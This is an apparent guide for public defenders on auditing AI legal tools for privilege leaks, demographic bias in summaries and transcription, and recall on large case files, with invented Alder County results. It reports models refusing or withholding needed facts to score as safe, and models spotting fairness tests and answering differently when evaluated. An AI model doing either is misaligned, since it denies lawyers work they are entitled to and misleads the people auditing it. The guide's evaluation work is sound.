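No public benchmark appears to test specifically whether a tool protects attorney-client privilege. The closest is AgentLeak, which includes 250 legal scenarios on subjects such as managing discovery and protecting privileged material. Final answers leaked protected information in 35.0% of the legal runs, the highest rate among the benchmark's four fields. In another 34.9%, the final answer didn't leak protected information, but the agents had passed it to each other or stored it in shared memory.

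These figures come from older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from a strict standard that counts unnecessary sharing inside the system as a leak. Such sharing may never reach an outsider if the tool runs on an office's own server, but with a commercial product it could end up in the vendor's logs. In a smaller test of what agents send to outside tools, El Yagoubi and colleagues found unneeded sensitive data in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. An office that allows web search should therefore check the search terms as well as the answers.

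Two related projects do not measure leakage. *TRIDENT* (2025) draws on the bar association's confidentiality rule to test whether models refuse unethical requests, such as a request for ways to leak client details to the press anonymously. A model could refuse every such request and still put a client's secret in a routine letter. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) used a small local model to find sentences covered by a different privilege, which lets governments withhold records of their internal deliberations. A similar classifier might help defenders flag privileged text, but it would not show whether another tool leaks it.

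### When the tool withholds facts from its own lawyer

A tool can get a perfect leak score by refusing every request. One agent in Goel and Gurevych's study leaked in only 18.8% of tasks, partly because it refused 41.9% of them. It leaked in 32.4% of the tasks it attempted. Because refusals lower the leak rate across all requests, the office should report that rate, the rate among attempted requests, and the share refused.

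A lawyer can see when a tool refuses a request but may never notice that an answer is incomplete. In one CIMemories task, the model has to write to a defense attorney to prepare case strategy, and GPT-5 included only 46.7% of the legal facts marked as necessary. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave the model stricter privacy instructions, it leaked less but left out more of what the recipients needed. This trade-off isn't inevitable. Goel and Gurevych found three simple measures that reduced leaks by 33 to 36 percentage points and made the agents more likely to include the required information.

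To test for over-withholding, Alder County has a client's own lawyer request facts from that client's file, such as everything the client said about where he was that night. The score is the share of needed facts missing from the answers. Some of the test files should describe violence, drugs or sexual abuse, because a tool that avoids these subjects would fail on much of a defender's work.

### What 300 clean attempts allow

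Alder County cannot measure memorization in the commercial product, so it divides its 300 attempts per tool equally among the other three kinds of leak. In this invented result, neither tool reveals any protected information, so both meet the office's requirement.

By the rule of three, the true leak rate could be as high as about 1%. If the office makes 10,000 queries a year and they leak as often as the test attempts, it could have up to about 100 leaks a year. The upper limit for any one kind of leak is 3%, because the office tested each kind only 100 times. If 500 of the year's queries are letters to people outside the office, as many as 15 could reveal something they shouldn't.

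Everyday queries should leak less often than attempts designed to cause leaks, but testers can miss leaks, and the 1% limit assumes they catch every one. If Alder County had searched only for exact markers, and these caught 8% of leaks as they did in AgentLeak, the true rate could have been as high as about 12% even if the search found none. Refusals also weaken the result. If a tool had refused 100 of the 300 requests, the limit based on the remaining 200 would have been 1.5%.

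A much lower limit would take thousands more clean attempts, so it is more practical to use the test to reject tools that leak often and reduce the remaining risk in other ways. Alder County requires permission checks that remove other clients' files before they reach the model, and a lawyer reads every letter before it goes out. The office also repeats the test whenever the vendor changes the model, because *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that even harmless extra training can make a model worse at keeping private facts out of the wrong messages.

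## Testing for demographic bias in text and transcription

A tool that protects confidentiality can still treat clients unequally. Given the same facts, it might describe one man as "upset" and another as "threatening". It might predict a longer sentence because of a client's name, which would make a bad plea offer look reasonable. It might also mistranscribe a jail call because of the caller's dialect, accent or language, and miss a statement that supports an alibi.

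Publications that raise concerns about bias in summaries often warn of it without measuring it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites research suggesting that people describe the same crime very differently depending on the race and gender of those involved, and warns that AI summaries of incident reports could amplify these differences. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) points to summaries of health records whose emphasis varied with the patient's gender.

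*Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) tested how models summarize interviews in which people told their life stories. The summaries misrepresented people in ways that varied with race and gender, and larger models were not reliably better. The models also gave too little weight to painful events and described them too positively. That could hurt a client at sentencing, where a traumatic history may be the best argument for leniency.

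### Building pairs that differ in one cue

A paired test gives a tool two inputs that differ only in a demographic cue and compares the outputs. The method comes from studies of human discrimination, in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under different names. Alder County, the invented office, follows six steps:

1. Choose a task and write a realistic file for it, such as a two-page police report.
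2. Decide what to compare before seeing any output. It could be a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether the summary makes the client sound more threatening than the report supports, or a number, such as a predicted sentence in months.
3. Copy the file and change only the cue.
4. Have two people check that both copies state the same facts.
5. Run each copy in a new session with the same settings, and run some copies twice to see how much the output changes by chance.
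6. Replace the names in the outputs with "the client", so that graders cannot tell which version they are reading.

Names are the easiest demographic cue to change. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) used 40 names that Americans strongly associate with a particular race and gender, with the surnames Washington and Becker. A test needs many names because any single name may also suggest wealth or age.

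Testing for dialect bias takes more care. Researchers use the matched guise, a method from linguistics that presents the same content in two dialects. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) pairs a sentence beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" in African American English with one beginning "I am so happy when I wake up" in standard American English. The word "be" can mark a habit in African American English, so "he be at work" means he is usually at work. Changing it to "he is at work" would make it a claim about the present, which is a different fact in an alibi. Someone who speaks the dialect should write or check these pairs.

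Software can produce the second version, but it makes mistakes. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) had two models rewrite consumer complaints in 36 styles that suggested different ages, regions, education levels and incomes, with instructions to preserve every fact. When two other models checked a sample, one flagged important factual changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and the other in 11.7%. An office with only 200 pairs can have people read them all.

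An auditor can easily change the race stated in a prompt, but a model may react to the mention of race itself. Salinas and colleagues avoided this method because GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt gave a person's race. An office should still test the effect of stating race, because police reports routinely include it.

Immigration status is the hardest cue to use fairly because it can matter legally. A guilty plea may lead to a noncitizen's deportation, so a tool should treat plea offers to citizens and noncitizens differently. Alder County changes status only in tasks where it is irrelevant, such as summarizing a traffic stop. It separately checks that the tool mentions deportation when a plea could cause it. For their test of predicted sentences in *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) similarly dropped cases in which the detail they were changing could affect the lawful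 outcome, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

Both groups must also get the same base files. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) describes a side test in which Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale when the instructions were reworded. But the two groups had received different job applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 on shared applications.

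As with its leak tests, Alder County checks that the test can detect a difference. It adds ten pairs of reports in which only one report in each pair mentions a knife, so the two summaries should differ.

### Counting the pairs that differ

Alder County writes 200 different police reports and makes two versions of each, one with a name most Americans associate with Black men and one with a name they associate with white men. Graders mark each summary as "too threatening" or "fair". These are the invented results for the commercial product:

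| | White-associated name: too threatening | White-associated name: fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-associated name: too threatening** | 14 | 18 |
| **Black-associated name: fair** | 6 | 162 |

The product's summaries unfairly made the person seem threatening for 32 of the 200 Black-associated names (16%) and 20 of the 200 white-associated names (10%).

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain the gap. It ignores the 176 pairs in which both summaries got the same grade, because they reveal nothing about which name did worse. That leaves 24 pairs, split 18 to 6. If the name made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is:

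*p* = 2 × [C(24,18) + C(24,19) + … + C(24,24)] ÷ 2²⁴ ≈ 0.02

Here C(24,18) is the number of ways to choose 18 pairs out of 24. A common shortcut compares (18 − 6)² ÷ 24 with a standard statistical table, but the exact calculation is safer when few pairs differ.

A *p* of 0.02 is fairly good evidence that the name affects the summaries, but it does not measure the size of the effect. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is 1.3 to 10.7 points. Alder County's plan allows a measured gap of at most five points, so the product fails.

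The open model also gives different grades to 22 pairs, but they split 12 to 10. The gap is one point and *p* is about 0.83, so the open model passes. But the gap's interval runs from −3.6 to 5.6 points, so the test hasn't ruled out a gap slightly above the limit.

An office that tests several cues is more likely to find a gap by chance. With four independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, but at the resulting 0.0125 the product's result would no longer be significant. Alder County had named this comparison as its main test in its dated plan, so it keeps the 0.05 threshold and treats the other cues as exploratory.

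### What studies of dialect, names and sentencing have found

The best-known results on dialect come from old models. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4, using tweets in African American English and standard English. In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a statement by the defendant. They convicted in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

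No defender would ask a model for a verdict based on a tweet, so these rates do not predict what a summarizing tool would do. The study is more useful for showing that testing a tool with direct questions about race can miss bias. The traits that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly associated with African Americans were all positive when the prompts mentioned the group directly, but all negative when the prompts contained only the dialect.

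Newer open models still make some of these associations. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten of them on 260 sentences, measuring the probability each model gave to adjectives for a tenant, neighbor or roommate. On average, negative adjectives were roughly 17% more probable after African American English than after standard English. But the effects were only modestly larger than those of trivial changes, such as whether a person liked red or blue. In some pairs of opposites, including "dirty" and "clean", both words became more probable. These results are good evidence that dialect affects the models, but they are a weak guide to what the models would write in a case summary.

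How a tester presents the text can also change the result. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and aggression. The gap between dialects was larger when both versions of a tweet appeared together. If lawyers plan to ask a tool which of two witnesses sounds more credible, the office should test that request as well as separate summaries.

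Older models' answers also varied with the name in the prompt. Salinas and colleagues combined 42 prompts with their 40 names and ran each combination 100 times, for 168,000 responses. GPT-4 suggested lower opening offers for a bicycle or car when the seller had a Black-associated name, and across the study's scenarios, names associated with Black women got the worst results. Adding descriptive details sometimes widened the gap, while giving a relevant number, such as the car's estimated value, removed it in most scenarios. Including a sentencing range in the prompt might likewise keep a predicted plea value from varying with the name, but the study did not test this.

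Current models do much better on such tests. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. None of the 36 planned comparisons found a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale than those with white names, but this difference was not reliable after the correction. These results are fairly strong evidence that large name effects have disappeared from these models' simple ratings. They are weaker evidence about long summaries or race conveyed through dialect.

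Stating a person's race can have opposite effects in different types of case. An average would hide part of each effect, so an office should look at results for each type. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared calls that described the suspect as a Black man with identical calls that gave no race. Across 11 models, the description slightly raised the urgency assigned to an English-language call about an aggressive drunk outside a bar, but lowered it for a call from someone being followed home at night.

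The test by Hu, Xue and colleagues comes closest to sentence prediction. They took 1,100 Chinese court documents and changed details such as the defendant's gender or wealth, or whether the trial was public, to create 177,100 versions. Of the 15 models they ran with output randomness set to zero, 14 showed significant bias overall. Where gender affected sentencing, women generally got shorter sentences, which matches research on human courts. Newer and larger models were not consistently fairer.

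The results may not apply to the best current models, because most of the 16 models in the study were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering. They also may not apply to American sentencing, which differs from Chinese sentencing. The predictions were poor as well, missing the real sentence by more than five years on average, so an office would have had good reason to reject these models as sentence predictors before considering bias.

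### Small gaps and missing gaps

A small average gap can still affect many people. If a tool makes 10,000 decisions about members of one group, a gap of half a percentage point means 50 more bad results than at the other group's rate. In defense work, one of those results could be a summary that makes the evidence sound worse than it is and leads a lawyer to recommend a plea.

Averages also hide inconsistent treatment of individuals. Priest tested three systems that decided how a company should respond to a complaint. In the final test on new complaints, the share of people who received money differed by no more than half a percentage point between age, education and income groups. Yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. In the one system for which Priest broke down the causes, the simulated writer's background accounted for only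 about 1.6% of the variation between versions. Much of the rest came from which model rewrote the complaint, the particular wording, and chance.

Alder County's open model has a similar problem. It passes the test for a gap between groups, but changing the name changed the grade in 22 of 200 reports. Running the same report several times with the same name would show how many of those changes would happen anyway. If most would, the tool is unreliable rather than racially biased, and the remedy is to check every summary more closely.

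Finding no gap doesn't prove that a tool is fair. The test may be too small, as the open model's interval shows, or it may use the wrong cue. A tool's output can vary with dialect or immigration status even if it doesn't vary with names. Removing names from files might not help much. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes research in which the prose of résumés still revealed the writers' demographic identity after identifying details were removed.

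A model's output may also show that it has identified the request as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models several applications that were identical except for the names and asked what the request was for. In 89% of cases, the models answered that it was a test of fairness or bias, and they ranked the applications as equal every time. When the applications also varied in quality, the models gave that explanation unprompted only 2% of the time. An office can make its test less obvious by using ordinary requests and running the two versions in separate sessions.

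If a test finds a gap, a fix that helps one tool may harm another. Priest rewrote every complaint in a single plain style before the model made a decision, which cut the education gap in GPT-4o-mini by 94% and the income-related gap by 87%. But the same step reversed two gaps in another system, and it did not make individual decisions more stable. A client's exact words may also be evidence, so defenders could use a plain-English rewrite to sort files but would need the original for anything they submit or argue.

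### Word error rates and a missing "never"

Bias can enter a transcript before any model summarizes it. The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Word error rate treats every word as equally important. Suppose a client speaks 100 words on a jail call, including "I never told him to bring the gun." A transcript that leaves out ten filler words, such as "um" and "like", has a word error rate of 10%. A transcript that leaves out only "never" has a rate of 1%, even though it turns a denial into an admission.

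The best-known study of racial disparities in speech recognition, by Koenecke and colleagues in 2020, compared five commercial systems on more than 2,000 matched recordings. Mojarad and Tang (2026) report in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* that the word error rate was roughly double for speakers of African American English. The gap was just as large when speakers used identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it mainly to how the systems processed sounds rather than to vocabulary or grammar.

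Those systems are out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English. The gap between mainstream American speech and minority accents did not reliably shrink over time. For some accents, a newer generation was much worse than the one before, in one case by 65 percentage points. This is another reason to repeat the audit after an update, even if the vendor reports better average accuracy.

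Mojarad and Tang looked for the causes of transcription errors by running five speech models on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. They studied two features of African American English: omitting "is" or "are", as in "she happy", and dropping a final consonant, so that "test" sounds like "tes'". Omitting "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance more. Dropping a consonant mainly caused errors in that word and barely changed the overall rate. Those errors can still matter in a case, because the missing sound may be the one that marks the past tense.

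Larger or better-trained versions of the models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature. Mojarad and Tang also describe earlier work showing how a system can turn "be comin'" into "became". A lawyer reading that transcript would not learn that someone came regularly.

For these reasons, Alder County measures whether each transcript preserves the meaning of key statements. It writes 100 of them, including denials, times and places, and builds them into invented calls. Paid speakers of African American English and of standard English record the calls over a jail phone line, each in their own dialect. The invented results are:

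| Tool | Meaning kept, African American English | Meaning kept, standard English | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | 95 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 96.5% | 3 points |
| Open model | 92 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 95.5% | 7 points |

Both tools meet the office's 95% mark overall, but the open model's transcription software exceeds the five-point limit on the gap between dialects. It kept the meaning of eight statements only when they were spoken in standard English, and of one only when it was spoken in African American English, which gives a *p* of about 0.04 in McNemar's test. That *p* is somewhat too low, because several statements come from the same speaker. The office decides to try another open speech model and repeat the test with more speakers.

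Some clients get no usable transcript. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of Haitian Creole, Igbo and Wolof, which a system may not support. An average word error rate would leave these clients out because there is no output to score. An office should list the languages its clients speak and report unsupported ones separately. If its clients switch languages mid-sentence, its test calls should include speakers who do the same.

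### Words nobody said

Speech software can also invent whole sentences. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's widely used open speech model, on more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a disorder that affects speech and language. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, such as ones that added violence or made false associations.

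Even a 1% rate matters because a lawyer may not notice an invented sentence that is fluent and fits the conversation. The errors were more common in recordings with long pauses or little speech, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Clients who speak haltingly because of a disability may therefore be at greater risk. The same paper describes a later test in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech.

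Newer systems also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on noise-only files, for which the correct transcript is blank. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the files, while a system trained to recognize uncertain sound did so for 4.5%. The files were chosen to provoke this error, so it should be less frequent on ordinary calls. Other speech models have also been trained on Whisper's transcripts and may reproduce its mistakes, so an office cannot assume that a product is safe because it uses a model other than Whisper.

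Alder County adds silence, slamming doors and background television to its test calls. It reports invented sentences separately from the word error rate, because five invented words in a 5,000-word call would raise that rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Whether to label race in recordings

Comparing error rates between groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, built a test set from 27 British police recordings without labeling anyone's perceived race, ethnicity, gender or age. There are good reasons to omit these labels, since they would be guesses based on appearance or voice and would attach sensitive information to identifiable people who never agreed to take part.

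But leaving out the labels can hide unequal treatment. The best system in this test attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. If it assigned officers' words to Black members of the public more often than to white ones, the published scores would not show it. Mustafa and Husain cite studies that found disparities in face analysis and speech recognition by breaking down results by group.

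For speech, an office can avoid most of this conflict by testing with speakers who have agreed to provide the information. Alder County's paid speakers describe their own dialect and background. Mojarad and Tang used research interviews with African American speakers, so nobody had to guess their race from a police recording. Testers can also label features of speech, such as a missing "is", instead of a person's race.

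Real case files are harder to test for bias. An office could use clients' self-reported race, store it separately from the recordings, and publish only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals. This would not cover witnesses or bystanders, and the office shouldn't guess their race from their appearance. Some disparities in how tools interpret real footage will therefore stay unmeasured, and the office should note this in the audit record.

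### Fairness measures that conflict

Even with complete labels, a tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a tool flags jail calls that mention the alleged crime for a lawyer to review. Half of the calls in Group A mention it, compared with a fifth of those in Group B. In each group, the tool finds 90% of these calls and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The error rates are equal, but 10% of the flagged calls in Group A are flagged wrongly, compared with about 31% in Group B.

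| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 100 | 100 |
| Calls that mention the crime | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 45 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90% | 69% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag on a call in Group B is much less reliable. To make 90% of Group B's flags correct while still finding 18 calls, the tool could wrongly flag only two of the other 80, or 2.5%. Group A's false alarm rate would then be four times as high. When the groups differ in how often calls mention the crime, only a perfect tool could find the same useful share of those calls in each group and also have equal false alarm rates and equally reliable flags.

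The right measure depends on which error would do more harm. If the main danger is missing a call that helps the client, the office should first compare the share of each group's relevant calls that the tool finds. If staff pass flagged calls to an investigator without listening to them, the reliability of the flags matters more.

A model can be equally accurate for two groups and still be biased against one of them. *LLMs on Trial* gives an invented example in which a model predicts 100 months for men and 200 months for women when the real sentence is 150 months for both. Both errors are 50 months, so comparing accuracy would not reveal that the model treats women far more harshly.

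Hu and colleagues found that the more accurately a model predicted judges' real sentences, the more bias it showed. A likely reason is that the real sentences were biased. If local judges punish one group more severely, a model that ignores group membership will predict their sentences less accurately than one that reproduces the difference.

Defenders may need both kinds of information. A client deciding on a plea should know what local judges are likely to do, even if it is unfair. But a lawyer who sees only a predicted sentence cannot tell how much of it reflects the facts and how much reflects the client's race. Alder County therefore excludes sentence prediction from its audited tasks. Its lawyers instead study sentencing disparities in court records, where they can see the comparison and challenge it.

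## Testing usefulness on long document collections

A tool that correctly answers every question about a two-page police report can still miss the one helpful page in a case with 100,000 records. In a case that large, the tool has to turn scans into text, split the text into pieces and search them before a model writes an answer, and it can lose the page at any of these steps. An office therefore needs test collections about as large and messy as its real ones.

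### How a tool loses a page

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) reports that some models have accepted a million tokens since 2025. But a collection of 100,000 records averaging 400 tokens each would contain 40 million, so the tool would have to work on it in pieces. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025) describes splitting long legal documents into overlapping chunks so that each keeps its context. Even then, a chunk from page 40 may contain a "he" who is named only on page 3.

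A model can also overlook text that fits within its input limit. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of a long prompt, and much worse when it was in the middle. This result is a reason to test for the problem, though newer models may do better.

Products that search the documents before answering can retrieve the wrong passages. In New Jersey, the best search model put only 37% of the relevant paragraphs in its first five results. If the model never receives the right page, its answer to the lawyer may be that the file contains nothing on the subject.

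If a police report appears in the file 30 times, its copies can crowd out other documents, but removing duplicates can also remove unique material. In *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues describe preparing a large email collection for a search test. They removed messages that had the same sender and recipients and nearly the same text, then learned that some of these had different attachments. In a criminal case, an attachment lost this way could be a second lab report.

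Software cannot read some scanned pages, and human reviewers have similar trouble. In the same test, reviewers could not judge about 4% of 49,285 documents because the image was missing or illegible, the text was not in English, or the document ran past 300 pages. The reviewers marked these documents as unjudged, but a tool may treat them as irrelevant, so the office should require a list of every file the tool could not read.

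Records also contradict each other. For example, one officer might write that a traffic stop began at 9:40 and another that it began at 10:05. A tool that finds only one of these reports will give a definite answer with a real citation, and the lawyer will not learn about the conflict, which may be the most useful fact in the file.

### Three tasks that need different tests

| Task | Example request | What the office prepares | What it measures |
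|---|---|---|---|
| Find every relevant record | "Find everything about the blue car" | Lawyers' markings on random samples, plus planted records | Recall and precision |
| Answer a question | "Who called 911 first?" | The right answer and the pages that support it | Share of answers that are right and cite the right page |
| Build a chronology | "List the events of May 3, with sources" | A list of events, times, sources and known conflicts | Events included, entries their sources support, conflicts shown |

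Success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. If 50 records mention a blue car and the tool finds only one of them, it may still answer a question about the car perfectly, even though its recall is 2%.

### What civil lawyers learned about finding everything

The best methods for the first task come from electronic discovery, the search for digital records that one side in a lawsuit must give the other. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and people often mistake high precision for thoroughness.

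Public testing began in 2006 with the Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST runs. In 2009, 11 teams searched 569,034 emails from the energy company Enron for records relating to an invented fraud lawsuit. For each of seven requests, a senior lawyer decided what counted as relevant and gave each team up to ten hours of advice, or 14 for one difficult request. The organizers then grouped the messages by which teams had selected them and sampled every group, including the messages no team had selected. Legal reviewers judged the samples for relevance, and teams could appeal to the senior lawyer.

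The teams disagreed widely. On one request, four teams together selected 6,063 messages, but only 101 appeared in all four sets. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that the results that established the value of computer-assisted review ranged from 86.5% recall with 67.3% precision to 69.2% recall with 88.4% precision. Most other methods tested did worse.

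A later TREC program, run in 2015 and 2016, aimed for recall as close to 100% as practicable. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, explain that the program also developed a closed environment in which developers could test systems without seeing sensitive data. One of its public collections contains 290,000 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, with 44 search topics and independent judgments of which emails are relevant to each. A defender's office could test a commercial product on these emails without exposing client information, though the product's model may have been trained on them.

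Generative AI has not clearly outperformed older machine learning at finding relevant documents. The law firm Redgrave compared two tools from the same vendor on 45,004 documents from a public archive about the opioid industry, and reported 87.7% recall for generative AI and 64.4% for the older tool. Cormack and Grossman point out that the older tool's figure counted only documents that contract lawyers had also approved, and those lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that an expert considered relevant. When the same restriction was applied to both tools, generative AI reached 59.5% recall and the older tool 64%. Without it, the figures were 88% and 97.2%, but the older tool reached 97.2% only after people had read about three-quarters of the collection.

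Cormack and Grossman also tested an older method of their own. After learning from 2,000 human decisions, it roughly matched the generative AI, and training took eight seconds on ordinary hardware once the documents were indexed. They own the trademark on a related method, and these results come from a single case. Still, an office with its own server could try the older method cheaply without sending files outside the office.

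Published scores also vary greatly between collections. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, reports 85% precision for the same generative AI product on 1,600 documents from a real case. The product's precision on the opioid archive was 28.6%.

### Estimating what the tool missed

Lawyers at a defender's office can check what a tool missed by reading a random sample of the records it discarded, since nobody there can read 100,000 records. The sample lets them estimate elusion, which is the share of discarded records that are relevant.

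Alder County's test collection has 100,000 records, made up of public emails and invented case files. (All the county's results here are invented.) The commercial product flags 5,000 of them, and 60% of these, or 3,000, are relevant. Lawyers then read 1,500 of the 95,000 discarded records and find six relevant ones:

elusion = 6 ÷ 1,500 = 0.4%

estimated missed records = 0.4% × 95,000 = 380

estimated recall = 3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 380) ≈ 89%

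Six is a small number, so the estimate is rough. The exact 95% binomial interval for elusion is about 0.15% to 0.87%. The product may therefore have missed from 140 to 825 relevant records, for a recall of roughly 78% to 96%. A sample of 6,000 with the same elusion would narrow the recall range to about 84% to 92%. Both recall ranges treat the 60% as exact, and they would be slightly wider if it came from a sample of 400 flagged records.

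Low elusion doesn't by itself show that a tool found most of the relevant documents. In this collection, a tool that flagged nothing would have an elusion of only about 3.4%, even though its recall would be zero. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a civil case on FindLaw, one side sampled 2,397 of 590,706 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. The elusion was less than 0.1%, but it implies that the search missed about 500 relevant documents.

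Samples of about 2,400 documents are common in electronic discovery. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces this to a calculation that 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion within two percentage points. For Alder County's 95,000 discarded records, two percentage points would be 1,900 records, five times as many as the product appears to have missed. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated the accuracy of such estimates.

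Sampling only the tool's discards also misses relevant records that people rejected. Suppose paralegals check the 5,000 flagged records and reject 2,000, but 15% of those rejected are relevant. They then keep only 2,700 of the estimated 3,380 relevant records, which lowers recall from 89% to about 80%.

Real reviews have shown much larger differences. In the Redgrave study, a sample of the older tool's discards suggested 100% recall, while the expert's sample of the whole collection gave 64%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* lists five more results, from *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024), in which sampling only the discards overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. The ACEDS article's author has advised plaintiffs, who benefit when companies must search more thoroughly. But courts handling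 lawsuits over insulin prices and Uber also rejected validation based only on discards.

Grossman and Cormack recommend a combined sample of 400 records that the review kept, 400 that people rejected and 1,600 that the software discarded. An independent reviewer reads them in mixed order without knowing which group each came from. Grossman and Cormack also advise against narrowing the collection by keyword first, because every step loses some relevant records. If a keyword search, a tool and a human reviewer each find 85% of the relevant records that reach them, only 61% remain after all three.

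Alder County runs the same test on its open model, which flags 9,000 records. About 3,150 of them are relevant, and a sample of 1,500 discarded records contains four relevant ones. Estimated recall is about 93%, with a range of roughly 84% to 98%. The open model's estimate meets the office's 90% mark and the commercial product's narrowly misses it, but the ranges overlap too much to show that one is better. The open model's precision is 35%, so staff would have 4,000 more records to read.

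### Records that help the client

A tool can score well on overall recall and still make the mistake that would hurt a client most. Suppose 20 of the roughly 3,380 relevant records in a case are exculpatory, meaning they tend to clear the client. A tool that missed all 20 would lose only 0.6 percentage points of recall. The lawyers' sample probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, since 1,500 records drawn from 95,000 would have only about a 27% chance of including any of the 20.

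Helpful records can also be harder to find because they look different from the rest. A work schedule that supports an alibi may not mention the robbery, the victim or the police. Grossman and Cormack make a similar point about civil cases, where most relevant documents resemble each other and may matter little. They consider a review deficient if it systematically misses an important kind of document that differs from the rest, even if the review's recall is high. They suggest searching the discarded documents for the kinds reviewers can anticipate.

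Missing favorable evidence can have constitutional consequences. According to Jenia Turner's abstract on Legal Theory Blog, a defense lawyer who defers too much to AI and therefore fails to uncover favorable evidence may be providing ineffective assistance of counsel. Prosecutors who rely uncritically on AI to look for exculpatory evidence can violate the defendant's right to due process if it misses some. Defenders therefore can't assume that prosecutors have already found all the favorable evidence.

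Alder County plants 40 helpful records in the collection to measure recall on them separately. They include alibis, conflicting witness statements, signs of an unlawful search and reasons for a lighter sentence. The commercial product finds 31 of them (78%) and the open model finds 36 (90%). The product's Wilson interval runs from about 63% to 88%, so it misses the 90% mark more clearly here than on relevant records in general. The open model meets the mark, though its interval extends down to 77%.

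Planting records also avoids arguments about relevance, because the lawyers know in advance why each one helps. But the lawyers may write records that are too easy to find. To reduce this risk, the office bases the planted records on helpful ones from closed cases, changes the facts, and gives several of them bad scans or dull file names.

### Moving one fact through the file

For the second task, Alder County asks 100 questions, four about each of 25 invented case files. Some questions have no answer in the file, and the tool must report that. Others have two conflicting answers, and it must report both. An answer counts as correct only if the cited page supports it.

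The commercial product answers 91 questions correctly and the open model answers 82, so only the product meets the 85% mark. After the adjustment for questions that share a file, the product's true rate could plausibly be between 80% and 96%.

These scores don't explain why a tool fails. A placement test can help, because it changes only where a fact appears and how the lawyer asks for it. In one of ten long files, the office adds a neighbor's statement that "Marcus was fixing my porch light until almost ten." It makes five versions of the file, with the statement at a different depth in each. One question, "Who was fixing the porch light?", uses the statement's words. The other asks whether anyone gives the client an alibi.

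The office first gives the tool the page by itself, to confirm that it can answer both questions. It also asks them about a version of the file without the statement, to check that the tool doesn't invent an alibi. The open model passes both checks for all ten files, then produces these results:

| Position of the fact | Question uses the same words | Question uses different words |
|---|---|---|
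| Start | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| One quarter through | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Middle | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Three quarters through | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
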